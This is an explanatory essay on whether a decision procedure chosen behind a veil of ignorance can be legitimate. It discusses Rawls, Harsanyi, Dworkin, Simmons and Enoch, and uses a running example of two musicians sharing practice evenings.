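# Can a decision procedure be legitimate if it is chosen by agents who do not know their own position?

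## What is a choice behind a veil of ignorance?

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in moral and political philosophy. It tests a rule by asking whether people would choose it if they did not know who they would be once it applied. Someone who might turn out to be a landlord or a tenant, healthy or ill, in the majority or the minority, cannot bend the rule in her own favour. Economists used versions of the idea from the 1940s on, but the American philosopher John Rawls named it and did the most to make it famous, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). Rawls used it to find principles of justice for a whole society. It also seems an appealing way to answer the narrower question of which procedures for settling disputes, such as a majority vote or a court, can legitimately bind the people who live under them.

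### Two musicians

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite described two men who live within earshot of each other and have to divide up their evenings of practice. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. Luke would rather have silence than have both of them play at once, while Matthew would rather both play than have silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every night whatever Luke does, and Luke has more to lose if they both play. Braithwaite used bargaining theory to give Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

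Rawls thought this absurd as an account of fairness. If Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas, the same analysis lets Matthew play as often as he likes. In Rawls's view, the calculation lacks a morally acceptable starting point because it takes each man's tastes and bargaining strength as given.

Now suppose that the two had to settle the rota before learning which of them would be the trumpeter. The threat disappears, even though neither man has become kinder, because neither knows whether it would be his to make. Each has to consider the 26–17 split from both positions and ask how bad it would be to be the pianist, and whether the trumpeter's nine extra evenings make up for it. Whether they would agree to alternate depends on what they want and how they deal with the risk, and the theories differ on both points.

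### From the spectator to the veil

In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith explained moral judgement by the viewpoint of an impartial spectator, who sets his own interests aside. In the twentieth-century versions, the spectator instead does not know his own position. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, identifies this change as the seminal step because it turns a moral question into a problem of choice under risk, for which economists already had a theory.

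In 1945, the economist William Vickrey imagined someone choosing between economies with different distributions of income, with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member". John Harsanyi reached the same idea independently in 1953. According to the biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles*, he wanted to refute the view that the utility functions economists use for risky choices have no bearing on social welfare. If a society has *n* members and the chooser has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, her expected utility is the sum of everyone's utility divided by *n*, which is the society's average utility. A chooser who maximises expected utility will therefore pick the society with the highest average utility, which is a utilitarian conclusion. Whether she should assume equal chances has long been disputed.

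Vickrey and Harsanyi hid slightly different things from the chooser. Vickrey's chooser does not know her income but keeps her own tastes. In 1960 he compared her to a prospective immigrant choosing between several communities without knowing what she would earn in any of them. From 1955 Harsanyi also required the chooser to take on the tastes of whoever she turns out to be. In the musicians' case, Matthew would ask under Vickrey's version how he would feel in Luke's place with his own tolerance for noise, while under Harsanyi's he would ask how it is for Luke, who cannot stand the noise. Mongin sides with Harsanyi, and doubts that someone who judges every position by his own preferences is detached enough from himself to make a moral judgement.

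Rawls called his theory justice as fairness. He published his first paper on it in 1957 and his book in 1971. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, pointed out that his own theory had come first. Rawls acknowledged in a footnote that something like the veil must have occurred to many people, cited Harsanyi's 1953 paper, and found the idea implicit in Kant.

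Rawls took what he added largely from the social contract tradition, in which Hobbes, Locke and others asked what form of government people would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Hume and Smith described the judgement of one person, whereas Rawls described an agreement among the members of a society. Locke's contract shows why Rawls thought such an agreement needs a veil. Locke's contractors know their sex, wealth and social standing, and on the encyclopedia's reading most of them could rationally sign away their equal political rights to a small class of propertied men in return for the benefits of government. The propertied men have the same kind of advantage over the others that Matthew has over Luke.

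### The parts of the original position

Rawls calls his full choice situation the original position. The veil is one part of it, and the other parts are assumptions about what the choosers want, what they may choose from, and what counts as a choice.

Behind Rawls's veil, the parties (the imagined choosers, not the real people who will live under the result) do not know their class, their social standing, or how strong or clever they are. They do not know their conception of the good, meaning their view of what makes a life worth living, or whether they dislike risk. They also do not know how rich their society is, what its politics are like, or which generation they belong to.

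The parties keep their general knowledge. They understand economics, politics and human psychology, and they know that their society is in what Rawls, following Hume, calls the circumstances of justice: resources are moderately scarce, and people make conflicting claims on them. Rawls allows the parties this knowledge because principles have to work among human beings. It counts against a conception of justice if people who grew up under it would never come to want to act on it. Each party tries to do as well as she can for herself, or for the citizen she represents, and is unwilling to sacrifice that interest to the others. She therefore tries to secure primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life.

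Rawls has the parties choose principles from a short list drawn from the history of philosophy, rather than invent their own. The list includes his own two principles, utilitarianism in a total and an average form, perfectionism (the view that a society should promote human excellence), some mixtures, and intuitionist views that balance several considerations against one another. The parties compare the items in pairs until one has beaten all the others. Rawls calls this "an unsatisfactory way to proceed", because the argument shows at most that one conception beats its listed rivals, and a longer list might produce another winner. The same problem arises when the method is applied to procedures. If the parties prefer majority rule to dictatorship and to a lottery, that is little evidence that they would prefer it to a voting system that was not on the list.

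The parties' choice must be unanimous, but this is easy to achieve because they all have the same information and the same kind of motive, so an argument that convinces one convinces all. Rawls says that one can view the agreement from the standpoint of a single person selected at random. Nobody can hold out for a better deal, because nobody knows which deal would be better for him. Rawls found one way the parties could still favor themselves. They know that they are contemporaries, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations and gain by it whoever they turned out to be. He prevents this by separately requiring them to choose a principle that they would want earlier generations to have followed. It is fair to wonder how much of an agreement this is if one person could make the choice alone, but Rawls's immediate aim was to eliminate bargaining, and the veil is enough to do that.

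Five formal conditions limit what may go on the list:

- Generality: a principle may not contain proper names or descriptions that pick out one person in disguise.
- Universality: it must hold for everyone, and be simple enough for everyone to use.
- Ordering: it must rank conflicting claims by something other than who would win a fight. This is the condition that Matthew's threat fails.
- Publicity: the parties assume that everyone will know the principles and know that the others accept them.
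- Finality: the principles are the "final court of appeal", and neither law, custom nor self-interest can reopen a question that they have settled.

Rawls thinks these conditions are reasonable given the role of principles of justice, and he relies on the theory as a whole to support them. He does not claim that they follow from the meaning of morality. Two of them, publicity and finality, are contentious. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that his doctrine might do more good if only an enlightened few knew of it, but the publicity condition prevents the parties from choosing a principle that would be kept secret in this way. Critics of finality doubt that justice should always override love or loyalty to particular people. Finality also raises the stakes for the parties, who must decide "once and for all" and cannot choose again when they see how things have turned out.

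### Rawls's two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. In the later wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, they come to this:

1. Everyone has an equal right to a fully adequate set of basic liberties. These include freedom of conscience, speech and association, equal political rights, and the protections of the rule of law.
2. Social and economic inequalities must satisfy two conditions. They must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last condition the difference principle.

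Rawls ranks these principles, so a society may not trade basic liberties for wealth, and fair opportunity comes before the difference principle. His best-known argument for choosing them relies on maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi thought that rule absurd.

The political rights in the first principle matter most for the question of procedures. They exclude any constitution that denies some citizens the vote without a justification in terms of liberty itself. They do not determine whether a legislature should decide by a simple majority or a two-thirds majority.

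### Thick and thin veils

The chooser behind Harsanyi's thin veil knows everything about everyone, including what each person wants, but does not know which person she is. Rawls's thick veil also hides the parties' aims and the particulars of their society. The thin veil is attractive because the chooser counts everyone's desires equally, and a defender can reasonably ask how anyone could judge institutions without knowing what the people in them want.

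Rawls replies that people's wants come partly from their institutions. An economic system satisfies existing desires, but it is also "a way of creating and fashioning wants in the future". For example, the members of a segregated society may have grown up with racial prejudice. Behind a thin veil, the chooser gives their prejudiced preferences the same consideration as any others, and she may approve a discriminatory law if those preferences are common and strong enough. She would then be judging segregation by desires that segregation helped to produce. Behind a thick veil, the chooser does not know about these desires, so she cannot count them.

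Rawls concedes that a utilitarian can condemn the prejudice on the ground that people with other attitudes would get more satisfaction over time. He still objects that her verdict depends on where the society starts. This objection seems right, but the thick veil also depends on psychological assumptions, since the parties have to want something, and Rawls admits that the psychological premises behind his primary goods may prove incorrect.

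In *The Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory*, von Platz (2017) argues that each veil expresses a prior view of what justice is. If he is right, the thickness of the veil is not a neutral technical choice, and Rawls's argument persuades only people who already accept the assumptions behind it. Someone who thinks that justice does not depend on human psychology, as G. A. Cohen's view suggests, would want a thicker veil than Rawls's, one that hides even the general facts. Von Platz also warns against applying Rawls's veil to other questions. Rawls designed it to find the best conception of justice for a democratic society, and a veil for the workplace or the family would need its own design. A veil for choosing voting rules presumably would too.

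### Justice, justification and legitimacy

Suppose that Luke and Matthew's neighbour works out a perfectly fair rota. Whether the division is fair is a question of justice. Whether the neighbour can support it with good reasons that both men could accept is a question of justification. These questions can have different answers. Sidgwick's secret utilitarianism, for example, might be the correct theory even if its few adherents could not openly defend it to everyone else. And even if the rota is fair and the neighbour can justify it, he may not walk in and confiscate the trumpet. Whether anyone may make and enforce the decision is a question of legitimacy. A residents' committee that both men had joined might have that right, and might keep it even when its rota was slightly unfair.

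Writers on the veil often confuse these questions, partly because Hobbes and Locke used an imagined contract to show which governments had authority. In von Platz's reading, Rawls instead uses the original position to rank conceptions of justice, not to establish political authority or a duty to obey. Rawls deals with authority through a separate liberal principle of legitimacy, which requires those who hold political power to exercise it according to principles that everyone subject to it could agree to as a free and equal person. The original position helps to identify those principles.

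Rawls's order of choice fits this reading, since the parties choose the principles first and then a constitution and a legislature in accordance with them. Procedures are still indispensable because the principles do not settle every case. For example, they do not determine how to weigh free speech against limits on campaign spending that would protect the equal worth of everyone's political rights. Reasonable citizens will disagree about this, and a legislature or a court will have to decide, sometimes wrongly. Legitimacy matters most in such cases because the losing side needs a reason to comply with a decision it thinks mistaken.

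A decision rule is easily confused with a decision procedure. A decision rule is how one party ranks her options under uncertainty, while a decision procedure is what the parties choose for settling matters in a group, such as majority voting or a coin toss. Suppose that alternating evenings is worth 5 each to the trumpeter and the pianist, and that a rota favouring the trumpeter is worth 9 to the trumpeter and 3 to the pianist. A party who follows maximin picks alternation, because its worst outcome is 5 rather than 3. A party who gives herself an even chance of each role and maximises expected utility picks the other rota, because its average is 6 rather than 5. Harsanyi's objection to Rawls over maximin concerns a decision rule, so it is not an objection to majority voting or any other procedure. Two people with opposite attitudes to risk could both choose majority voting, and two with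 the same attitude could disagree about it if they expected majorities to behave differently.

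## Can an agreement that nobody made give a procedure authority?

Suppose the neighbour now argues that Luke and Matthew would have agreed to alternate evenings if they had settled the rota before learning who would play the trumpet, so Matthew must stay quiet on Luke's nights. Matthew can reply that he never agreed to anything. The neighbour's rota may be right, but he still has to explain how an agreement that nobody made gives him, or any committee, the standing to enforce that rota.

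### A hypothetical contract is not a contract

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin granted that the parties would choose Rawls's two principles, but asked why their choice should matter to anyone else.

An actual contract is itself a reason to do what it requires. Someone who signs a bad bargain because he has misjudged his interests still has to keep it, and the other side need not show that the terms were wise. A hypothetical contract has no such force because, as Dworkin writes, "it is no contract at all".

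He illustrates this with a poker game. In the middle of a hand, two players find that the deck is one card short. The first proposes to throw the hand in, and the second refuses because he is about to win. The first may say that the second would have accepted this rule if they had discussed it beforehand. That is probably true, but it is only a roundabout way of saying that the rule is fair and sensible. If the second player could rebut that claim, the imagined agreement would give him no further reason to throw the hand in. Sometimes the imagined agreement is not a sign of fairness. The second player might have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted a game and the first insisted on it, in which case he is lucky that the subject never came up.

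Another of Dworkin's examples is closer to a choice behind the veil of ignorance. On Monday the owner of a painting does not know what it is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have done so on Monday. The argument from the original position seems to have the same form, since it holds people to terms that they would have accepted when they knew less. Dworkin contrasts this with a doctor who gives a transfusion to an unconscious man. The man's hypothetical consent matters because his will was already inclined that way when the doctor acted, whereas Matthew is awake and refusing.

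A defender of Rawls might argue that the two principles are in everyone's interest, instead of appealing to an agreement. But they can be in everyone's interest only *ex ante*, before people know their positions. Judged *ex post*, after the veil lifts, some people would have done better under another principle. Similarly, a bet on the horse with the best odds is in the gambler's interest before the race even if the horse loses. *Ex ante* interests also change with knowledge. Someone holding a ticket on a longshot might gladly sell it before the race for twice what he paid, but that does not entitle anyone to take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win.

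Dworkin rejects the view that Rawls's veil of ignorance only keeps out unfair principles. If a principle that lets talented people exploit their talents is obviously unfair, he argues, Rawls can reject it for that reason and does not need the veil. If it is not obviously unfair, the veil does more than exclude unfairness, because it changes what it is prudent to want. In that case, Rawls has not shown that the cautious principle people would choose behind the veil serves the interests of talented people as they actually are.

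Imagined choices can still be useful. Clayton (2015), in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning*, points out that Dworkin relies on hypothetical reasoning in his own theory of justice. Dworkin objects to treating the imagined choice as a commitment, and Rawls had an answer to that objection.

### Working out one's own convictions

Rawls expected people to ask why they should care about an agreement that never took place. He answered that we already accept the conditions built into the original position, or that reflection could persuade us to. He later called the original position a device of representation. For example, the parties do not know their class because most of us think that "this would benefit people of my class" is not a good reason for a principle of justice. The parties' reasoning then shows what this conviction and others like it together imply.

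According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hypothetical agreement creates no new duties. Its purpose is "to help us work out what we now think". If its premises represent our deepest convictions, they commit us to the conclusion whether or not we ever agree to it. Similarly, someone who accepts the axioms of geometry cannot reject a theorem on the ground that she never promised to believe it.

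This reply concedes the point about poker, because it now rests the procedure's authority entirely on the reasons rather than the agreement. Dworkin reads Rawls in much the same way, treating the original position as a halfway point in a longer argument. He looks for the start of that argument by asking what sort of theory would use a contract at all. A contract gives everyone a veto, which a theory that aimed above all at the greatest average welfare would have no reason to do, so the theory behind the contract must start from individual rights. The basic right cannot be a right to pursue some particular goal, because the parties do not know their goals. Nor can it be a right to liberty, because Rawls has the parties choose the basic liberties to protect other things they value. That leaves a right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions, which the veil enforces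 by ruling out favouritism.

If this is correct, any authority that a voting rule gets from the veil comes ultimately from the right to equal concern and respect. But people disagree about what that right requires. Dworkin himself notes that one person might think careers open to merit satisfy it, another might demand equal incomes, and a third might want the highest average welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. The original position is meant to decide between such views, but it can do so only with further assumptions about what the parties want and how they handle risk.

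### Does fairness pass from a situation to its result?

Rawls also had a more ambitious idea of how the original position works, which he called pure procedural justice. In pure procedural justice, the outcome is fair because of the procedure that produced it, and there is no independent standard to judge it by. If gamblers make a series of fair bets, for example, any final distribution of their money is fair. Rawls contrasted this with two cases in which we know in advance what the right result would be. When one child cuts a cake and another chooses, the procedure reliably produces equal shares. A criminal trial aims to convict the guilty and only the guilty, but it sometimes fails.

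According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls wanted the original position to work like this "at the highest level". If the parties are fairly situated, the principles they agree on are fair, and so are the laws and institutions those principles require.

If the musicians Luke and Matthew toss a coin for Saturday evenings and Luke wins, the toss gives him a claim to Saturdays. If they never toss it, he has no claim just because he might have won. Rawls makes the same point about gambling. Fair bets could have led to almost any distribution of money, so almost any distribution would count as fair if nobody had to actually make the bets. Schmidtz, in *Justifying the State*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of argument for government. Teleological arguments compare forms of government by how well they serve certain goals, while emergent arguments place constraints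 on the process by which a government arises. An imagined meeting behind a veil is not part of how any government arose.

The best reply is that the original position, unlike a coin toss, involves no luck. The parties all reason alike, so the premises fix the result, and anyone can carry out the procedure by thinking it through. This seems right, but it makes the original position more like a proof than a lottery. The coin toss gives Luke a claim he did not have before, whereas a proof gives its conclusion only the support its premises already had. The original position therefore passes justification to the principles, but it is hard to see how it could also pass on authority if the premises had none.

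Whether a starting point is fair depends on its purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer may fairly ask about an applicant's skills and reliability, but the same kind of knowledge would be prejudicial in an agreement on the basic principles of a society. We therefore need a view about what is relevant to the decision before we can say which starting point is fair.

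### Circularity and reflective equilibrium

Rawls openly adjusts the original position in light of the principles the parties choose. If the parties as he described them permitted slavery, he would look for a mistake in the description rather than conclude that slavery is just. Critics find this circular, since an author who can keep changing the premises will eventually get the conclusion he likes. Harsanyi described his chooser differently and concluded that the chooser would favor maximizing average utility.

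Rawls's defence is a method he calls reflective equilibrium. It begins with our convictions about particular cases, some of which are firmer than others. In Dworkin's example, most people are more certain that a state acts unjustly when it executes its own innocent citizens than when it kills innocent foreign civilians in war, and they would give up the second conviction more readily. We then look for principles that account for these convictions and guide us where we are unsure, for example about large differences in wealth. Where the principles and convictions conflict, we may revise either, and we continue until they fit. The principles must also have some appeal of their own. If someone proved that all our convictions served to keep one class in power, we would distrust the convictions rather than adopt class rule as a principle.

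The method is circular in the sense that every part of it is open to revision. Rawls still cannot reach whatever conclusion he wants, because a change he makes to save one judgement has to be plausible in itself and will alter other results too. Dworkin asks the harder question of what the original position adds if the two principles already fit our convictions. It might add quite a lot for procedures. Few people have firm convictions about whether a legislature needs a second chamber or a two-thirds majority, so they might learn something by working out what their firmer convictions about equality imply.

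Dworkin also argues that this method makes better sense on a constructive model of morality than on a natural one. On the natural model, convictions are like observations of a moral reality. The method then makes little sense, because discarding a stubborn conviction to suit a theory is like a naturalist rubbing out footprints that do not match his idea of the animal. On the constructive model, people use their convictions to build a consistent public programme, much as a judge facing a new kind of claim, such as one for invasion of privacy, looks for a principle that would both justify the earlier cases and settle this one. People who hold power over others owe them this sort of consistency, whether or not there is a moral reality to discover. The constructive model also implies that groups with different convictions will properly reach different results.

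The method can show some people who reject the starting convictions that they are inconsistent, such as someone who objects when another religion rigs the constitution against hers but would rig it against the other. If someone's views are consistent and she puts the triumph of a class, or some ideal of how people should live, above any individual right, the method can show her only that other people have a coherent position. Von Platz admits this about Rawls's argument. This limit may be tolerable in a theory of justice, since every argument needs premises, but it is worse in a theory of legitimacy, because the state will coerce her too and cannot claim to be only holding her to her own beliefs.

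### The right kind of state and the right to rule

Suppose these problems have solutions and everyone can see which procedure the parties would choose. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the political philosopher A. John Simmons gives reason to think that this would still not be enough to give the procedure authority.

Simmons holds that justifying an institution means answering objections to it, sometimes by showing that nothing better is available and sometimes only by showing that the institution does no wrong. People who try to justify the state are usually answering the anarchist, who thinks that all states are immoral or that people would be better off without them. They need only show that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having no state. Legitimacy, by contrast, concerns a particular state's right to rule particular people, and Simmons thinks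 this right depends on the actual history of the state's dealings with them. He takes this model from Locke, who held that nobody comes under another's political power without his own consent.

Simmons uses Robert Nozick's theory to separate the two. Nozick argued that a minimal state, which protects people and does not redistribute their property, could arise without violating anyone's rights. If so, that kind of state is justified. But if a conqueror imposed a minimal state on a population by force, it would have no special right to rule them, even though it would be the right kind of state.

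The same gap appears in the musicians' building. If the parties would choose a residents' committee that decides by majority vote, their choice supports the committee in the next building just as well, yet that committee has no authority over Matthew's trumpet playing. Parties behind the veil can select a type of procedure, but something else, such as having joined the committee, must connect Luke and Matthew to a particular instance of it.

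Simmons observes that almost nobody chose to live in a state, so if legitimacy requires consent, few states if any are legitimate for all their subjects. Dworkin suggested to him that the natural rival to Locke's consent view is that people owe allegiance to the reasonably just community in which they grew up. Simmons is sceptical of this alternative. Even if it were right, it would not show that a choice imagined behind the veil can give a procedure authority, because growing up in a community is also an actual relationship to it.

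Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy is meant to work without actual consent. The version in *Political Liberalism* (1993) requires only that all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse the essentials of the constitution. Von Platz thinks this principle is what Rawls really owes to the contract tradition. It has two advantages over a direct appeal to the original position. It applies to the constitution rather than to each statute, so a law can be mistaken, and even somewhat unjust, without losing its claim to obedience. It also does not require the parties to single out one best procedure, since citizens might reasonably accept several.

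Rawls's principle still depends on what people could accept, and the word "reasonably" allows the theorist to set aside some actual refusals. A constitution might meet his condition before anyone had adopted it, or just after one country's army had imposed it on another. The principle is plausible as a limit on how governments may use their power, but it does much less to explain how a particular government came to have the right to use it.

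### Attempts to rescue hypothetical consent

Some philosophers think Dworkin's objection proves less than people suppose. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls it the "standard indictment" and argues that it does not apply to moral principles. Nobody thinks the rule against needlessly harming people binds only those who have consented to it, so a philosopher who uses hypothetical consent to explain why the rule holds is not offering it as a substitute for actual consent. Actual consent does seem relevant to political principles, because states enforce them. Even so, Stark argues in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* that hypothetical consent can make political arrangements legitimate even if it cannot create an obligation to obey them.

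David Estlund proposed a different remedy, which he calls normative consent. *Against Normative Consent* (2016) illustrates it with someone who needs another person's car to get urgent medical care. The owner may have a duty to consent, and on Estlund's view, if she wrongly refuses, she is still bound by the terms she ought to have accepted. But an emergency serious enough to give her that duty may also be serious enough to permit taking the car without any appeal to consent.

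Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives this worry a general form. Applied to the state, it runs as follows:

1. The state has authority in virtue of the fact that people would consent to it.
2. They would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as the dangers of life without a state.
3. If A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
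4. So the state has authority in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying that authority.

Enoch accepts the first four steps of the argument but resists the fifth. Many different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If we only need to know that it dissolves, "it is soluble" may be a better explanation than a description of its structure. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have agreed to a transfusion out of love of life, fear of death, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. Her doctor need not care which, as long as she would have agreed.

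He then compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused treatment. One is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious objection to transfusions, and the other is merely afraid of needles and wishes that he were not. It seems more troubling to treat the first than the second. Enoch explains this by distinguishing two concerns within autonomy. Non-alienation means living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty means having the final say. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because a doctor who asks what the Christian Scientist would have wanted is taking her commitments seriously, but it cannot serve sovereignty. When Enoch asks his daughter for the salt and she withholds it for the sake of his health, no deep commitment of his is at stake, but the decision is still his, whatever he would have decided under better conditions.

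In politics, people care a great deal about who decides. A dictatorship that respected everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship, and Enoch concludes that accounts of political authority that rest on hypothetical consent are "hopeless", even though his purpose is to defend hypothetical consent.

The original position fares even worse than his argument requires. Hypothetical consent respects the Christian Scientist because it preserves what she cares about most and sets aside the accident that she is unconscious. But a thick veil sets aside what she cares about most. She would not know that she was a Christian Scientist, so whatever she agreed to behind the veil would not express her faith. Rawls can reply that the parties would protect freedom of conscience because any of them might turn out to have such a faith. That is a good reason for the principle, but it concerns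 believers in general and does not depend on her own will.

### Asking the people themselves

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a real discussion, where only the better argument counts. He pressed this point against Rawls in a 1995 exchange. A philosopher can work through the original position alone, but people often discover their own interests, and how a rule would affect others, only by arguing about it. Citizens who inherit a finished theory have also lost the chance to work out the terms of their common life themselves. Von Platz notes that democrats of this kind might want political debate to take place with full information, and so without a veil.

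This comes closer to giving people the final say, but it also means that Matthew, the trumpeter, takes part with full knowledge of his advantage. Habermas excludes his threat by allowing only arguments to count. Real meetings do not satisfy that condition, so Habermas too has to ask what people would accept in a better discussion than the one they are having. A discussion also cannot include children or people not yet born. And it has to end, usually with a vote, so the participants need a procedure before they have agreed on one.

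Rawls answered that the original position is itself something for citizens to use and criticise in their discussions. For example, Luke could ask Matthew at a residents' meeting what rota he would want if he did not know which instrument he played, and the residents could then decide. The question might change Matthew's mind. But the committee's authority to enforce the rota would come from the meeting and from Matthew's membership. This still leaves open whether he must comply once he knows that the rota has left him worse off.

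### Who decides what the veil hides?

Someone has to design a veil before anyone can choose behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties lack facts that would be morally irrelevant to their choice. The designer therefore has to make a moral judgement about which facts are irrelevant before the parties make theirs. If she hides their religion, for example, she has judged that the truth of a religion is no basis for a constitution. A believer who thinks that a state ought to honour the true faith will reject this veil. Pointing out that the parties would choose religious freedom doesn't answer the believer's objection, because they would make that choice behind the same veil.

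Enoch raises a similar question about hypothetical consent in general. Someone might have consented in infinitely many situations, so why does one of them count? Presumably that situation counts because people in it would respond better to the relevant reasons. But then the theorist needs a view of which reasons are relevant to choose the situation.

The designer could try to justify her veil with a second one, arguing that people who did not know their religion would choose to keep religion out of the matter. Someone would then have to design the second veil, justify it with a third, and so on without end. Rawls stops the regress by appealing to convictions supported by reflective equilibrium, in particular the equal standing of persons, which he does not derive from the parties' choice. A justification can reasonably stop there, but a philosopher, a drafter of constitutions or the developer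 of an AI system is still deciding for other people which facts about them matter.

Those people could choose the veil themselves, but they would know who they were when they did so. Suppose that most residents of Luke and Matthew's building play an instrument. A veil that reveals this may lead to a rule that favours players, while one that hides it may lead to a rule that better protects people who want quiet. The residents can work this out in advance, so they may vote on the veil much as they would have voted on the rota. They would also need a rule for counting the votes, which is the kind of rule they wanted to use the veil to choose.

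## Which positions might a party occupy, and how likely is each?

Whoever designs a veil of ignorance has to decide who the parties might turn out to be, as well as what they may know. In the case of the two musicians, there are only two roles, but a party's choice still depends on how likely she thinks each one is. The rota is worth 9 to the trumpeter and 3 to the pianist, while alternating evenings is worth 5 to each. She prefers the rota if she gives herself an even chance of each role, but she would prefer to alternate if she put her chance of being the trumpeter below one in three. She has no evidence for any particular chance, including a half.

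### From no evidence to equal chances

Under the principle of insufficient reason, someone who has insufficient reason to think one of two possibilities more probable than the other may regard them as equally probable (Gustafsson 2018, *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*). Laplace applied this to a person who draws from one of two urns without knowing which one she has. The urns hold different proportions of black and red balls. Laplace reasoned that she should start by treating the two urns as equally likely. Rawls sees the attraction of this, because she can then reason about the urns as she would about a coin she knew to be fair, and revise the probabilities as she draws more balls. A party behind the veil, however, learns nothing about her position until her choice is final, so she cannot revise her initial probabilities before choosing.

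Rawls reconstructs the argument for average utility in stages, using Vickrey's example of a prospective immigrant choosing among societies. At first she knows her abilities and enough about each society to predict how she will do in it. Next she becomes unsure what role her talents will win her, and estimates her chance of each role from what she knows. Then she forgets her abilities and assumes that she is equally likely to be any member of the society. Finally she forgets her tastes as well. From the second stage on she maximises expected utility. She first bases her probabilities on evidence about herself and the society, but by the end she bases them only on the principle of insufficient reason.

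Harsanyi's equiprobability assumption, that a party has a 1/*n* chance of being each person, belongs to the last two stages. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, points out that the principle of insufficient reason is a rule for forming beliefs, whereas maximin is a rule for choosing actions. A party who rejects equal chances is therefore not committed to maximin or any other decision rule.

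### Why Rawls refuses these probabilities

Rawls thinks a probability can support a rational decision only if it has some basis in particular facts. It should reflect what someone knows about the forces that affect the outcome, though it need not come from statistics. Behind his thick veil, the parties have no such knowledge of their own society.

Rawls also argues that the parties choose for their descendants as well as themselves, and that people are more reluctant to take great risks for others than for themselves. A party would want to be able to show her descendants that her decision was well founded. If one of them turned out to be a serf, she could not justify her choice well by saying that serfdom had seemed unlikely, because she had no facts on which to base that estimate. Rawls adds that the parties can largely avoid this gamble by choosing his two principles, which protect their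 liberties and a reasonable standard of living whoever they turn out to be.

According to Gustafsson, Rawls also wanted to keep the parties from estimating the facts that the veil is meant to hide. This seems a weak reason to exclude equal chances in particular. A party who believes she has a one in a hundred chance of being each resident is no closer to knowing which resident she is, and she cannot use the belief to favour herself.

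Gustafsson also reads Rawls's ban more narrowly than some of Rawls's own wording suggests. On his reading, the parties may not estimate what their actual society is like or who they are in it, but they may use objectively based probabilities for the risks people would run in various possible societies. Otherwise they could not compare principles for distributing those risks.

Rawls's demand that probabilities have an objective basis is the most doubtful part of his case. He says that he has assumed it, and he denies that Bayesians and more traditional theorists disagree about it. But in the theory of subjective expected utility that Peres describes, a probability measures an agent's uncertainty and shows in the bets she would accept. Harsanyi's argument relies on this sort of decision theory, so he has no reason to grant Rawls the assumption. The argument from descendants is more persuasive,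 but it supports caution rather than a ban on probabilities, because a party could accept that she has an equal chance of being each person and still refuse to risk serfdom.

Equal chances might have an objective basis if people's positions changed at random. Rawls considers an argument of this kind adapted from the economist F. Y. Edgeworth. If a government maximises utility in each of a long series of decisions, everyone can expect to gain in the end, because later gains will make up for earlier losses. The argument requires each decision to have small, temporary effects that are largely independent of the others. It also requires either that people move between social positions at random or that something else spreads the benefits evenly. Rawls's counterexample is abolishing tariffs on imported food. Workers in new industries get cheaper food, but landowners may lose permanently, and no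 later decision need compensate them. He allows that Edgeworth's reasoning may suit lesser questions of policy. For example, it may suit a residents' committee that regularly decides small matters, such as where to put the bins and what colour to paint the stairs, but not a committee that votes once on whether to ban musical instruments.

### Counting people and counting classes

A party who accepts equal chances still has to know which outcomes are equally likely. Harsanyi's wording varied. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, quotes one passage in which each party has the same chance of occupying any social position, and a later one in which each has the same chance of ending up in any individual's position, with that individual's tastes. If no two people are equally well off, there are as many positions as people, and the difference hardly matters. But if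 income or some other primary good defines a position, many people will share the same position.

Suppose that society A has 90 workers with 10 units of well-being each and 10 owners with 60 each, while society B gives all of its 100 members 20. A party who maximises expected utility will prefer A if her chance of being an owner in A is greater than one in five. Her chance depends on how she lists the positions:

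| Positions that she treats as equally likely | Chance of being an owner | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1/10 | 15 | 20 |
| Workers and owners | 1/2 | 35 | 20 |
| Three trades of workers, and owners | 1/4 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Four trades of workers, and owners | 1/5 | 20 | 20 |
| Five trades of workers, and owners | 1/6 | 18.3 | 20 |

She chooses B if she counts people, but A by a wide margin if she counts workers and owners as two classes. She can then reverse her choice by dividing the workers into carpenters, weavers, miners, porters and cooks, even though this makes nobody in either society better or worse off.

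She can prevent this by giving each class a probability proportional to its size. Her chance of being a worker is then nine in ten, however many trades she distinguishes. Weithman argues that the equiprobability assumption has to take this form when classes differ in size, but it requires the parties to know how large the classes will be under every principle on their list. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, likewise observes that Harsanyi's argument fails without information about how common each social role is.

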